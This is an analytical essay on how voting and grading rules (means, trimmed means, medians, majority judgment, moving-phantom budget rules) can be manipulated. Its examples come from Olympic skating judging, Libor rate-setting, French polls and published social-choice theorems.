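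At the 1997 European championships, Zagorodniuk was second and Candeloro third before Vlascenko skated. Vlascenko finished sixth, but his performance reversed the order of the other two. A new skater can do this because he pushes a rival down one place on some judges' lists but not on others. Balinski and Laraki report that the outcry led the International Skating Union (ISU) to adopt the "one-by-one" rule in 1998. This rule compared every pair of skaters by counting how many judges preferred each. It ranked skaters by how many opponents they beat or tied, and broke ties in this ranking by the total number of judges' votes each skater received across the comparisons. The 2001 Four Continents championships used this rule.

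After the scandal over the pairs event at the 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union (ISU) replaced judges' placings with points. According to the ISU, a panel now has at most nine judges. The system drops the highest and lowest scores for each element, such as a lift or a spin, and for each programme component, such as presentation, then averages the rest. On a full panel, seven marks count each time, but a judge whose mark is dropped for one element may have her mark counted for the next.

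### Ice dance at the 2026 Olympics

Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France won the ice dance in Milan with 225.82 points. Madison Chock and Evan Bates of the United States came second with 224.39. The competition had two parts, a rhythm dance and a free dance, and the French judge's marks in the free dance were disputed. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that she gave the French couple 137.45 points, which identifies her as the first judge on the official score sheet. Her marks for the Americans add up to about 129.7, almost eight points less.

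The American judge preferred the American couple by 4.1 points, according to totals reported by Metro Weekly. Olympedia notes that five of the nine judges had the Americans ahead in the free dance. But medals depend on total points, so the size of each judge's preference matters.

The marks for the free dance are in the ISU's *Judges Details per Skater* (2026), and a second ISU sheet covers the rhythm dance. Applying each rule separately to every element and component in both dances gives these totals:

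| Rule | France | United States | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all nine marks | 225.04 | 224.07 | France by 0.97 |
| Trimmed mean, the official rule | 225.82 | 224.39 | France by 1.43 |
| Median | 226.58 | 227.89 | United States by 1.31 |

Judges mark how well a couple performs each element on a scale from −5 to 5. In the free dance, the French judge gave the French couple the panel's median mark on each of their nine elements. Her preference showed mainly in her marks for the Americans, which were one step below the median on seven elements and equal to it on the other two.

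On each of those seven elements, her mark was tied for the lowest with at least one other judge's, and the rule dropped only one of the tied marks. If she had given the median on all seven, the Americans would have scored 0.85 points more, and France would still have won. Under the plain mean, the same changes would have added only 0.66 points. When a judge's mark is tied for the lowest, trimming gives that judge more influence than plain averaging does.

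The marks can't show why the judge gave them, and the judges who agreed with her on an element may have seen the same faults. The ISU defended the judging and said a range of scores was normal. AP reported that the Americans would have won if her score had been "removed from the equation entirely". Removing just her free dance marks, and trimming the other eight judges' marks as usual, puts the Americans slightly ahead in that dance but leaves France about 0.4 points ahead overall.

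The median would have ignored her low marks for the Americans, but it would have given other judges more power. On three of the Americans' elements in the free dance, five judges gave a 5 and four gave a 4. Two judges gave a 5 on all three. If either of them had given a 4 instead for the curve lifts and one of the other two elements, the Americans' total under medians would have fallen by about 1.8 points and France would have won. Under the official rule, the same two changes would have lowered the Americans' total by about 0.26 points. When marks are whole numbers and the contest is close, the median can let a small disagreement decide the medal.

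Golden Skate reports that the ISU has since announced a system for evaluating judges, based on three seasons of data from 84 competitions and more than 500 judges. The ISU will use the resulting rankings to appoint judges for the world championships. This could help with judges who shade their marks by one step, since a small difference is much easier to detect when it is repeated over many competitions than in a single event.

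### Libor

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or Libor, was a set of benchmark interest rates used in loans and other financial contracts. Every morning, each bank on a panel stated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks. The calculation dropped roughly the highest and lowest quarter of these submissions and averaged the rest. The US dollar panel had 18 banks, so four submissions were dropped at each end and ten were averaged. Euribor, a similar benchmark for the euro, dropped the highest and lowest 15 per cent.

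The banks that set the rate also stood to gain or lose money from it. *Are Interest Rate Fixings Fixed?* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2012) describes two motives for misreporting. A bank could submit a low rate to make its own finances look healthier, or push the benchmark up or down to profit from contracts linked to it. In 2008, Deutsche Bank calculated that it could gain or lose €68 million from a change of one basis point (0.01 percentage points).

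In 2012 a US regulator fined Barclays $200 million for attempted manipulation and false reporting, and later that year UBS agreed to pay $1.5 billion. Published messages between Barclays traders and the staff who submitted the bank's rates provided evidence of manipulation on particular days. The submissions themselves were weak evidence, since banks often moved from one side of the average to the other within a day, possibly for ordinary reasons.

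Eisl and colleagues explain why trimming did not make a single bank harmless. On 29 June 2012, seven banks submitted rates for three-month loans in Australian dollars, and the calculation dropped the highest and lowest and averaged the other five. If the lowest bank had instead matched the highest, its submission would still have been excluded, but the highest bank's 4.03 per cent would have replaced the second-lowest bank's 3.99 per cent in the average. The benchmark would have risen by 0.04/5 = 0.008 percentage points, or 0.8 basis points.

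They repeated this calculation for up to 1,895 days between January 2005 and June 2012, changing the lowest one, two or three submissions to match the highest. The table gives the average effects on three-month rates, in basis points, and the size of each panel at the end of the period.

| Benchmark | Banks | Change by one bank | Change by three banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar Libor | 7 | 1.13 | 3.47 |
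| US dollar Libor | 18 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| Euribor | 43 | 0.17 | 0.54 |

Three banks acting together could move the US dollar rate more than three times as far as one bank could, even though the calculation dropped enough submissions to exclude all three. Each bank that moved its submission from the bottom to the top pushed another low submission out of the average and brought another high one in.

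Trimming gave the least protection when the banks' submissions were furthest apart. Before July 2007, three banks could move the US dollar rate by 0.16 basis points on average. From July 2007, during the financial crisis and its aftermath, they could move it by 2.15 basis points. Around the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008, the highest and lowest submissions were more than 100 basis points apart.

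Eisl and colleagues also tried other rules on the same submissions. The plain mean was the easiest to manipulate. The median reduced the average effect by about a third compared with trimming, a modest improvement, probably because Libor already dropped about half the submissions. These estimates hold the other banks' submissions fixed and assume that the lowest bank moves to the top, so they measure how much banks could have moved the rate, rather than how much they did.

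Some banks may have known exactly how far it was worth exaggerating. Eisl and colleagues cite Snider and Youle, who found that submissions clustered around the cutoffs beyond which the calculation dropped them. A bank that wants to move the benchmark gains nothing by going past a cutoff, and a more extreme submission might attract attention.

Larger groups of banks may also have worked together. Pascall's *Tail Wagging the Dog* reports that in 2013 the European Commission settled with eight financial institutions for €1.7 billion over an alleged cartel in interest rate derivatives. The University of Amsterdam's *UvA economists crack Libor and Euribor scandals as cartels* (2017) describes research showing that whole groups of major banks could have colluded, and that the benchmarks remained vulnerable after the reforms made or proposed by then. Many people had thought such large cartels impossible,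 since banks with different contracts would want the rate to move in different directions.

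## From grades to rankings and winners

Most panels grade several items to rank them, and a grader may care more about the ranking than about any one final grade. The median's guarantee then no longer applies, because the grade he wants for one item depends on the grades the other items get.

### Raising one item or lowering the other

Suppose item B has a higher final grade than item A, but one grader gave A the higher grade. Balinski and Laraki call a rule strategy-proof-in-ranking if such a grader can neither raise A's final grade nor lower B's. They prove that no grading rule satisfying their axioms has this property.

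When the highest median wins, a grader can sometimes change the winner by misreporting a grade. Suppose four graders give A 2, 4, 8 and 9, and give B 3, 7, 8 and 9. The fifth thinks A deserves a 6 and B a 5. If he writes those grades, B wins with a median of 7 to A's 6. If he writes 8 for A instead, A's median rises to 8 and A wins.

He could not have lowered B's median, because his grade of 5 was already below it. This illustrates a weaker property that the median does have, which Balinski and Laraki call partial strategy-proofness-in-ranking. A grader who disagrees with the order of two items may be able to raise the median of the one he prefers or lower the median of the other, but never both.

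To prove it, let $r_A > r_B$ be his grades for the two items. Under the median, he can raise A's final grade only if $r_A \le a$, and lower B's only if $r_B \ge b$. If he could do both, then

$$r_B \;\ge\; b \;>\; a \;\ge\; r_A,$$

which contradicts $r_A > r_B$. The proof works for every order function, and Balinski and Laraki show that no other rule satisfying their axioms has the property. Under the mean, a grader can raise one item and lower the other at the same time, unless his grades are already at the ends of the scale.

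The proof also shows which graders to worry about. If $r_A \le a$, the grader was harsh, grading both items no higher than the panel did, and he may be able to raise his favourite's final grade. If $r_B \ge b$, he was generous, grading both no lower than the panel did, and he may be able to lower the rival's. A grader who put A above its final grade and B below its final grade cannot move either final grade further in A's favour.

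### Majority judgment and its tie-break

Majority judgment is Balinski and Laraki's method for ranking items by their median grades. Each grader gives every item a grade, often a word rather than a number, and the item with the highest median wins. When the number of graders is even, the lower of the two middle grades counts as the median.

Items often share a median, especially on a short scale. The method then removes one copy of that grade from each item's list, compares the medians of the remaining grades, and repeats this until the items differ. With nine grades, numbered from the highest, $r_1$, to the lowest, $r_9$, the comparison runs through the list in the order

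$$r_5,\ r_6,\ r_4,\ r_7,\ r_3,\ r_8,\ r_2,\ r_9,\ r_1.$$

Two items remain tied only if they have exactly the same grades.

On a small panel, this tie-break weakens the partial guarantee. Suppose three graders give A 9, 5 and 2, and give B 9, 5 and 4. Both medians are 5, and B leads because its next grade is 4 and A's is 2. If the same grader gave A the 5 and B the 4, he can both raise A's median to 9 and lower B's next grade to 0.

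Large electorates can use a shortcut to rank two items with the same median. Let $p$ be the share of voters who graded an item above its median and $q$ the share who graded it below. The largest of the two items' four shares decides the order. If it is a $p$, that item ranks higher, and if it is a $q$, that item ranks lower. Balinski and Laraki show that the partial guarantee holds for this version.

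In the 2011 French poll of 991 voters, Nicolas Sarkozy and Jean-Pierre Chevènement both had a median grade of "Poor". Sarkozy had 46.9 per cent of his grades above "Poor" and 41.3 per cent below, while Chevènement had 43.1 per cent above and 32.2 per cent below. The largest of these four shares was Sarkozy's 46.9 per cent above "Poor", so he ranked higher, although he also had a larger share below "Poor" than Chevènement.

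Jennings compares this tie-break with two others. David Gale suggested using $p - q$, which would put Chevènement ahead by 10.9 points to 5.6. Jennings himself proposes

$$\frac{p-q}{2(1-p-q)},$$

which puts Sarkozy ahead again, by 0.24 to 0.22. His complaint about the standard rule is that it jumps where $p$ and $q$ are equal, though he thinks it the least open to manipulation of the three.

Dominique de Villepin was close to such a jump in the same poll. His median was "Acceptable", with 40.1 per cent of grades above it and 39.3 per cent below, and he ranked third. If about four voters had moved him from above "Acceptable" to below it, he would have dropped behind François Bayrou. Lowering his median would have taken about 106 voters.

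### Nine judges and six skaters

The marks from the men's short programme at the 2001 Four Continents championships show how one judge can affect a ranking. The table gives judge 2's marks, the means, and the three grades that majority judgment compares first.

| Skater | Judge 2's mark | Mean | Median ($r_5$) | $r_6$ | $r_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldredge | 11.6 | 11.42 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
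| Li | 11.2 | 10.93 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.0 |
| Savoie | 10.8 | 10.81 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Honda | 11.2 | 10.72 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 10.9 |
| Weiss | 11.1 | 10.73 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Tamura | 10.8 | 10.64 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.8 |

Judge 2 wanted the order Eldredge, Li, Honda, Weiss, Savoie, Tamura. Her presentation marks broke ties between skaters she gave equal totals. Averaging puts Savoie third, Weiss fourth and Honda fifth. But if she gives the six skaters, in her preferred order, 12.0, 11.9, 11.8, 11.4, 10.2 and 10.2, their means become 11.47, 11.01, 10.79, 10.77, 10.74 and 10.58, which gives the ranking she wants. Balinski and Laraki report that each of the nine judges could get their preferred order this way without changing the order of their own marks.

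Majority judgment ranks the skaters in the order shown in the table. Judge 2 can't raise Honda or Weiss, because her marks for them are already above their medians. But she can lower her mark for Savoie from 10.8 to 10.6. His marks, from highest to lowest, are then 11.1, 11.1, 11.1, 10.8, 10.8, 10.6, 10.6, 10.5 and 10.5. The tie-break works out as follows.

- Savoie's median is still 10.8, so he, Honda and Weiss remain tied.
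- His sixth mark is now 10.6. Honda's is 10.7, so Honda moves ahead of both Savoie and Weiss.
- Weiss's sixth mark is also 10.6, so the fourth marks decide. Weiss has 10.9 and Savoie 10.8, so Weiss moves ahead too.

The result is the exact order she wanted, and it takes less dishonesty than averaging would. The smallest change that produces this order under the mean is to take 0.8 off Savoie's mark and add 0.2 to Honda's, while under majority judgment she needs to change only one mark by 0.2.

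Balinski and Laraki also find that judge 2 can make the final ranking match her own. The next table applies the same tie-break to all nine judges and gives, for each, a change that would bring the final ranking closer to that judge's own.

| Judge | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weiss from 10.6 to 10.7 | Weiss passes Honda |
| 2 | Savoie from 10.8 to 10.6 | Honda and Weiss pass Savoie |
| 3 | none helps | |
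| 4 | Savoie from 10.8 to 10.7 | Honda passes Savoie |
| 5 | Honda from 10.8 to 10.9 | Honda passes Savoie |
| 6 | Honda from 10.9 to 10.5, Weiss from 10.9 to 10.6 | Tamura passes both |
| 7 | none helps | |
| 8 | Tamura from 10.6 to 10.8 | Tamura passes Weiss |
| 9 | Honda from 10.7 to 10.6 | Weiss passes Honda |

This agrees with Balinski and Laraki's account except for judge 8, who can lift Tamura from sixth place to no higher than fifth, not to third as they say. He can raise Tamura's median to 10.8, but Tamura's sixth mark would then be 10.7, below Savoie's 10.8. Honda also has a sixth mark of 10.7 and beats Tamura on the fourth mark.

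The median therefore does much better than the mean here. Only one judge in nine can get exactly the order he wants, and none can use his marks to change the first two places to his liking. But seven of the nine can still improve the ranking from their own point of view, by changing their marks too little to attract notice. Four of those seven (judges 1, 2, 4 and 9) change no medians and affect only the tie-break. These four would have achieved nothing if the organiser had let Savoie, Honda and Weiss share third place.

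### How often manipulation works

One competition could be unusual, so Jennings simulated at least a million elections for each combination of method, number of voters and number of candidates. He drew every voter's opinions at random, with all opinions equally likely. He then checked whether one voter who knew all the other votes could get a winner they liked better by giving the top grade to every candidate they preferred to the current winner and the bottom grade to the rest. The table shows how often this worked.

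| Candidates | Voters | Mean | Majority judgment | Linear median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 21.0% | 12.2% | 12.8% |
| 3 | 100 | 7.2% | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| 6 | 10 | 30.6% | 17.9% | 18.8% |
| 6 | 100 | 10.7% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 3.5% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

Majority judgment leaves roughly half as many opportunities for manipulation as the mean, and the linear median does almost as well. But the mean does best against a voter who changes his grades at random. With three candidates and ten voters, a random change helped him 2.2 per cent of the time under the mean, 2.9 per cent under majority judgment and 3.6 per cent under the linear median. The median's advantage is therefore against a well-informed manipulator.

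Jennings used whole numbers from 0 to 10 for the mean, six grades for majority judgment, and a scale from 0 to 100 for the linear median, and these differences affect the comparison. Random opinions also make the candidates nearly equal in merit, so close contests are more common than they would be in most competitions. Some methods based on rankings did better than all three grading methods. Under the Kemeny–Young method, which looks for the ranking that agrees best with the voters' pairwise preferences, an informed voter succeeded 11.3 per cent of the time with six candidates and ten voters.

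Balinski and Laraki tested strategic voting on real ballots from experiments held alongside the French Socialist Party's 2011 primary. They drew 10,000 random samples of 101 ballots and, in each, changed the ballots of 30 per cent of the voters who preferred the runner-up, giving him the highest possible grade or place and the winner the lowest. In Alfortville, this changed the winner in none of the samples under majority judgment and in 33.2 per cent under approval voting, where each voter approves or disapproves of each candidate. In Fresnes, it changed the winner in 10.7 per cent of samples under majority judgment and 99.9 per cent under Borda's method, which gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below him.

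Much of these gaps is due to how close the top two candidates were under each method. In Alfortville, they received 87.3 and 85.2 per cent under approval voting, while majority judgment gave François Hollande a comfortable lead. In Fresnes, Borda's method put the top two within half a point of each other. Balinski and Laraki acknowledge the effect of the margins in Alfortville. They did not try averaging the voters' grades, so their figures are little help in comparing the median with the mean.

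### Surprising winners

A method can be hard to manipulate and still choose badly when everyone is honest. *The strange "Majority Judgment"* (Laslier, 2018) gives an example with 101 voters and grades out of 20.

| | 50 voters | 50 voters | 1 voter | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 11 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

B wins, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer A. The median uses only the 51st of each candidate's sorted grades, where B leads by one point, while A's grades are higher at every other place.

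Balinski and Laraki discuss a very similar example of their own and call it extremely artificial. With $2k+1$ voters grading at random, they put the probability of the pattern it needs at around $1/2^k$, and they report that gaps in a candidate's grades, like the one between 0 and 10 here, have never appeared in their voting experiments. This is a good answer for an electorate but a much weaker one for a panel of five, where $1/2^k$ is a quarter and gaps in the middle are common.

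Their other reply is that a majority of voters can also choose badly. Suppose 40 per cent of voters grade C "Good", 35 per cent "Pass" and 25 per cent "Bad", while D gets 35, 30 and 35 per cent. C has the better grades. But the voters could be divided like this:

| | 5% | 35% | 35% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Good | Good | Pass | Bad |
| D | Pass | Bad | Good | Pass |

D then wins a direct vote by 60 per cent to 40. Any method that uses only each candidate's collection of grades, and ignores who gave them, must sometimes go against a majority. That is a defence of grading in general, but it doesn't explain why B should beat A in Laslier's example, where A has the higher mean, 14.4 to 5.5.

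Laslier also retells an example by Warren Smith, a mathematician who campaigns for averaging, based on the 2000 US presidential election.

| | 49% of voters | 3% | 48% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 20 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Nader | 6 | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Bush | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Nader wins with 3 per cent of first preferences because Gore's supporters graded him slightly higher than his own supporters graded Gore. If Gore's supporters had given Nader a 3, Gore would have won. They are generous graders in the sense of the partial guarantee, since they graded both men at or above each man's median, and they can help Gore by lowering Nader's grade.

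In Laslier's view, choosing the best median means finding the half of the voters who are easiest to satisfy and ignoring the rest. He imagines voters spread along a line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, who give higher grades to candidates nearer to them. If 49 per cent are spread evenly over the left half and 51 per cent over the right, the candidate with the best median stands at about 0.75, in the middle of the right-wing voters, although a majority would prefer a candidate at 0.51.

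However, the contest in that example is very close. Half the voters are within 0.245 of the candidate at 0.75, and half are within 0.250 of a candidate at 0.5. On a scale of six or seven verbal grades, the two candidates would almost certainly share a median grade, and the tie-break would decide between them.

### Supporters who make their favourite lose

In Laslier's next example, adapted from Zahid, nine friends choose between two restaurants. Restaurant A's median is "Quite good" and B's is "Acceptable", so they choose A. Two more friends then arrive who think A "Excellent" and B "Very good". Adding their grades leaves A's median at "Quite good" but raises B's to "Good", so the group switches to B even though both newcomers prefer A.

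The latecomers would have done better to stay away, which is known as the no-show paradox. Balinski and Laraki call this objection the only substantive argument that reviewers of their book raised against majority judgment, and they cite a 2008 article by Felsenthal and Machover for it.

Balinski and Laraki reply that the paradox is rarer in a large electorate than a tie in an ordinary election, and that it cannot arise on a small jury, where every judge must take part. They also prove that if A is winning with a median of $\alpha$, a newcomer who gives A at least $\alpha$ and B less than $\alpha$ cannot make A lose. The paradox therefore needs voters who grade both items high or both low, as the two friends did. They suggest that such a voter may not mind much, since he has pulled both final grades towards his own opinion.

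The second reply doesn't account for changes in the size of a jury, which happen when judges fall ill or organisers exclude them from grading their own pupils. Even with a fixed panel, the paradox shows who has a reason to misreport. The two friends could have kept A in front by calling B "Acceptable". Jennings makes the same point about his own examples, in which the extra voter could have saved his favourite by giving it a higher grade.

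He also shows that the linear median can prevent a no-show paradox. Six voters give A 90 and B 40, and five give A 10 and B 40. If a twelfth voter gives A 10 and B 0, A's median falls from 90 to 10 and B wins, even though that voter prefers A. A's linear median only falls from 54.5 to 50, so A still wins. But the linear median produces no-show paradoxes in other cases. Averaging never does, because a voter who grades A above B always adds more to A's total than to B's.

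### Partisans who use only the end grades

Steven Brams, an advocate of approval voting, feared that voters in many elections would give their favourites the highest grade and their most serious competitors the lowest. Balinski and Laraki, who quote him, remark that majority judgment would then amount to approval voting. They don't expect this to happen, because voters also care about the final grades and about the places below first. A voter who prefers A to B and B to C takes a risk by giving B the highest grade, which could help B beat A, or the lowest, which could help C beat B.

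Their best evidence from a real decision is the 2009 Louis Lyons Award for journalism, for which 19 judges graded five nominees on a seven-grade scale from "Absolutely Outstanding" to "Neutral". Of the 95 grades, 35 were either the highest or the lowest, and no judge used only those two. One judge gave a nominee "Outstanding" and the other four "Neutral", as a partisan might, but a blank line also counted as "Neutral", so he may have had no opinion of those four.

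Laslier thinks the incentive to exaggerate is real. Strategic voters focus on cases where their vote could matter, and under majority judgment these are mostly contests between two candidates with the same median. If both medians are "Fair", voters who prefer A have a reason to grade A above "Fair" and B below it, as they would under averaging. An honest voter who thinks A "Excellent" and B "Good" has no influence on which wins, and Laslier reports that people who tried the method online found this confusing.

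Laslier offers the history of Bucklin voting as a warning. Several American states and cities adopted versions of this system between about 1910 and 1930. Voters ranked the candidates, and lower rankings were added to the count until a candidate had the support of half the voters. Majority judgment similarly uses the highest grade that half the voters support. Many voters named only one candidate, though Laslier cautions that this may have been habit rather than strategy. The places that had adopted the system gradually gave it up.

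In the skating marks, seven judges could improve the order, and none of them needed to give a 0 or a 10, or to change a mark by more than 0.4 points. An organiser who looks only for 0s and 10s would miss all of them.

### When graders see different items

So far every grader has graded every item. A conference with thousands of papers can't do this, and neither can a city asking residents to judge dozens of projects. Laraki and Varloot (2023), in *Grading and ranking a large number of candidates*, extend the theory to panels where each grader sees only some items and may leave some of those ungraded.

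Since 2020, residents of Paris have been able to grade as many projects as they like for the city's participatory budget, using four verbal grades. The city converts each project's grades to percentages and ranks the projects by majority judgment. In 2022, about 150,000 people took part, and every project received at least 1,000 grades. LaPrimaire.org, which chose a citizen candidate for the 2017 French presidential election, instead asked each voter to grade five of the twelve candidates, chosen at random. Between 4,372 and 4,513 people graded each candidate.

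Random assignment keeps partisans from choosing which candidates they grade. In the Paris system, a project's supporters can grade it while people with no interest in it leave it blank. Counting a blank as the lowest grade would remove the advantage this gives the project, but it would also lower the grades of projects that few people know.

On small panels, luck in which graders an item gets is the larger problem. Suppose three lenient graders, who usually give 8, grade item A and give it 8, 8 and 7. Three severe graders, who usually give 5, grade item B and give it 6, 6 and 5. A ranks above B, with a median of 8 against 6, although B impressed its graders more.

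Laraki and Varloot's phantom-proxy rules replace each missing grade with a prediction of what the absent grader would have given, and then apply an order function. If the prediction is each grader's usual mark, A's list becomes 8, 8, 7, 5, 5, 5 and B's becomes 8, 8, 8, 6, 6, 5. The lower middle grade is now 6 for B and 5 for A, so B wins.

The correction gives graders some influence over items they never saw. If one of the severe graders marks other items more generously, so that his usual mark rises from 5 to 7, A's list becomes 8, 8, 7, 7, 5, 5 and A wins by 7 to 6. Laraki and Varloot's basic definition of strategy-proofness allows this because it covers only the items a grader has graded. They prove that his grade for one of those items cannot affect the result of another. An organiser who excludes a grader from judging a friend's work should therefore not use that grader's other marks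 to fill in the missing grade.

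## Grading on several criteria at once

Many panels grade several qualities of the same item, such as a dancer's technique and artistry. The simplest way to extend the median is to apply it to each criterion separately. If one grader gives 6 for technique and 9 for artistry, another gives 7 and 4, and a third gives 8 and 5, the medians are 7 for technique and 5 for artistry, a combination that no grader gave.

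### A separate median for each criterion

If the organiser adds up the median grades on each criterion, a single grader can change the total by at most the sum of the gaps between the other graders' two middle grades on each criterion.

In 1983, Kim Border and James Jordan proved when this method is strategy-proof. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, restate the theorem with two conditions. Every combination of grades must be a possible result, and each grader's preferences must be single-peaked and separable (the grade he prefers on one criterion doesn't depend on the grades for the others). Under these conditions, a strategy-proof rule that returns a result whenever every grader wants it must take a median on each criterion, with or without phantom grades. The paper also shows that a weaker condition on preferences is enough. Each grader must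 prefer one result to another whenever the first lies between the second and his ideal on every criterion.

A grader who cares about the total breaks even this weaker condition. Suppose he thinks a dancer deserves 8 for technique and 4 for artistry, and cares most that the total is 12. His two colleagues both give 5 for technique, and 3 and 9 for artistry. If he writes what he thinks, the medians are 5 and 4 and the total is 9. If he writes 7 for artistry, the medians are 5 and 7 and the total is 12. Since many competitions rank by the total, this is probably a common reason to misreport.

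The theorem also covers only a grader acting alone. *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness* (Peleg and Sudhölter, 1999) gives an example with three criteria in which three graders all gain by misreporting together, a form of vote trading.

### Grades that have to fit together

Border and Jordan's other condition fails when the grades are linked. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the first two.

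| | GDP per worker (euros) | Workers (millions) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Mean | 103,000 | 30 | 3,016 |

Each expert's figures are consistent with one another, but the medians are not. Multiplying median productivity by median employment gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while the median GDP is 2,900 billion. The means are inconsistent too, since mean productivity of 103,000 euros times mean employment of 30 million gives 3,090 billion, which differs from the mean GDP.

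A grading panel has the same problem if it asks for an overall grade as well as grades on each criterion. Suppose three graders grade technique and artistry (8, 2), (2, 8) and (7, 7), and each grader's overall grade is the sum of the two. The median grade is 7 on both criteria, which adds up to 14, but the median overall grade is 10.

Dietrich and List prove that choosing a cleverer rule can't solve this. Their Theorem 1 applies whenever the links involve three or more judgements at once. No rule can then meet all of these requirements:

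- it accepts any set of judgements that is consistent in itself;
- its result is always consistent;
- it treats all graders alike;
- when the panel divides between two complete sets of judgements, it doesn't favour either set because of its content;
- the result on each issue depends only on the judgements about that issue;
- if a grader changes his judgement to match the result, the result stays the same.

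By Theorem 2, every non-manipulable rule must have the last two properties. Therefore, no non-manipulable rule can meet all of the first four, which is Theorem 3.

A panel therefore has to give something up. It could use the mean, which violates the last requirement and gives graders a reason to exaggerate. When the overall grade is a sum, the means are always consistent, because the mean technique grade plus the mean artistry grade equals the mean total.

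It could also rely on the graders differing only in how strict they are, so that a stricter grader is at least as strict on every criterion. The same grader is then in the middle on every criterion, and the medians are that grader's own grades, so they must be consistent. An organiser can't count on this. The three experts violate it, since Expert 1 has the highest productivity figure and the lowest employment figure.

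The easiest requirement to give up is usually that the result on each issue depends only on judgements about that issue. The panel then takes medians for some basic quantities, which Dietrich and List call premises, and calculates the rest. This is natural for most competitions, since the total is by definition the sum of the criteria. For an economy, the choice of premises is less obvious and affects the answer. GDP is 2,756 billion euros if the premises are productivity and employment, but 2,900 billion if they are GDP and employment, in which case productivity is about 111,500 euros.

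This method is non-manipulable for the premises, but an expert can manipulate the result the panel calculates from them. For example, Expert 1 believes GDP will be 2,900 billion. If he claims there will be 27.36 million workers instead of 25 million, his figure becomes the median, and the calculated GDP rises from 2,756 billion to 2,900 billion.

### Dividing a budget

When a panel divides a budget among projects, the shares are linked too. Suppose first that the panel may leave money unspent but can't exceed the budget. If one member wants to split the budget equally between projects A and B, another between A and C, and a third between B and C, each project's median share is half the budget, and the medians add up to one and a half times the budget.

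Barberà and colleagues give the exact condition under which this can't happen when each of $m$ projects gets the $Q$th highest of $n$ proposals:

$$mQ > (m-1)n.$$

If the condition holds, at least one person's proposal matches or exceeds the result for every project. That proposal was affordable, so the result is too. With two projects, the median of an odd panel always satisfies the condition, but with three projects and three people, only the lowest proposal does. In general, a panel with no more members than projects has to use the lowest proposal for every project, which gives each member a veto over spending.

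If the panel must spend the whole budget, the medians can also add up to too little. When three people each want to give everything to a different project, every median is zero. Scaling the medians up or down to fit the budget can let people gain by misreporting, as Puppe and Rollmann's example showed.

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues solve this with moving phantoms in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019). As on a single scale, the organiser adds $n+1$ phantom grades to the $n$ real proposals for each project and takes the median. She starts with all the phantoms at zero, so every median is zero, and raises them on a fixed schedule until the medians add up to the whole budget. The phantoms have the same positions for every project.

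In one of their examples, three people divide 100 units, and the four phantoms are always at 0, $s$, $2s$ and $3s$.

| | Project A | Project B | Project C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Person 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Person 3 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Plain medians | 50 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
| Medians with phantoms at 0, 20, 40 and 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

The positions of the phantoms depend on the proposals, but Freeman and colleagues prove that nobody can gain by influencing them if each person wants to minimise the difference between the result and his ideal, summed over all the projects. The proof splits the effect of a misreport into two steps.

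1. Keep the phantoms where they would be if he told the truth. Any share that his misreport changes then moves away from his ideal, by the usual argument for a median. Call the total of these changes $Y$.
2. The shares may now add up to too much or too little, by at most $Y$. Moving the phantoms corrects this by changing all the affected shares in the same direction, so these changes add up to at most $Y$. At best, they undo the harm from the first step.

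This doesn't contradict Dietrich and List's Theorem 3, under which a grader can't move any single result towards his own judgement. Moving phantoms let him do this, but other results then move away from his judgement. In the example, Person 3 wants nothing spent on B. If he proposes 40, 0 and 60, each project gets 33⅓. B's share moves 6⅔ units towards his ideal, but the shares of A and C move a total of 20 units away from it.

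The result depends on how people weigh differences from their ideals. Suppose two people have the ideals 20, 60, 20 and 0, 40, 60, with phantoms at 0, $s$ and $2s$. Truthful proposals give the outcome 20, 40, 40. If the first person instead proposes 30, 50, 20, the outcome is 30, 40, 30. The differences from his ideal change from 0, 20 and 20 to 10, 20 and 10, which add up to 40 either way. He gains if he minds a second difference of 20 more than two differences of 10.

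The organiser also has to choose how the phantoms move. The evenly spaced phantoms in these examples give proportional results, as the linear median does. If six people want to spend everything on A, three on B and one on C, the split is 60, 30 and 10 percent. If the phantoms instead move from the bottom to the top one at a time, the rule minimises the total difference between the result and everyone's ideals, but a narrow majority can take everything. If 100 people want to spend the whole budget on A and 99 want to spend it on B, A gets it all. Freeman and colleagues prove that moving the phantoms one at a time gives the only efficient moving-phantom rule, so no moving-phantom rule is both efficient and proportional. In *Truthful Budget Aggregation*, De Berg, Freeman and colleagues (2024) found strategy-proof rules outside the moving-phantom family, but proved that these rules face the same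 limits on how closely they can guarantee a fair division.

### The geometric median

A panel can also treat each grader's set of grades as a single point. With two criteria, a grader who gives 7 and 5 is at the point (7, 5) on a graph. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the graders' points:

$$\text{final grades} = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert z - r_i \rVert.$$

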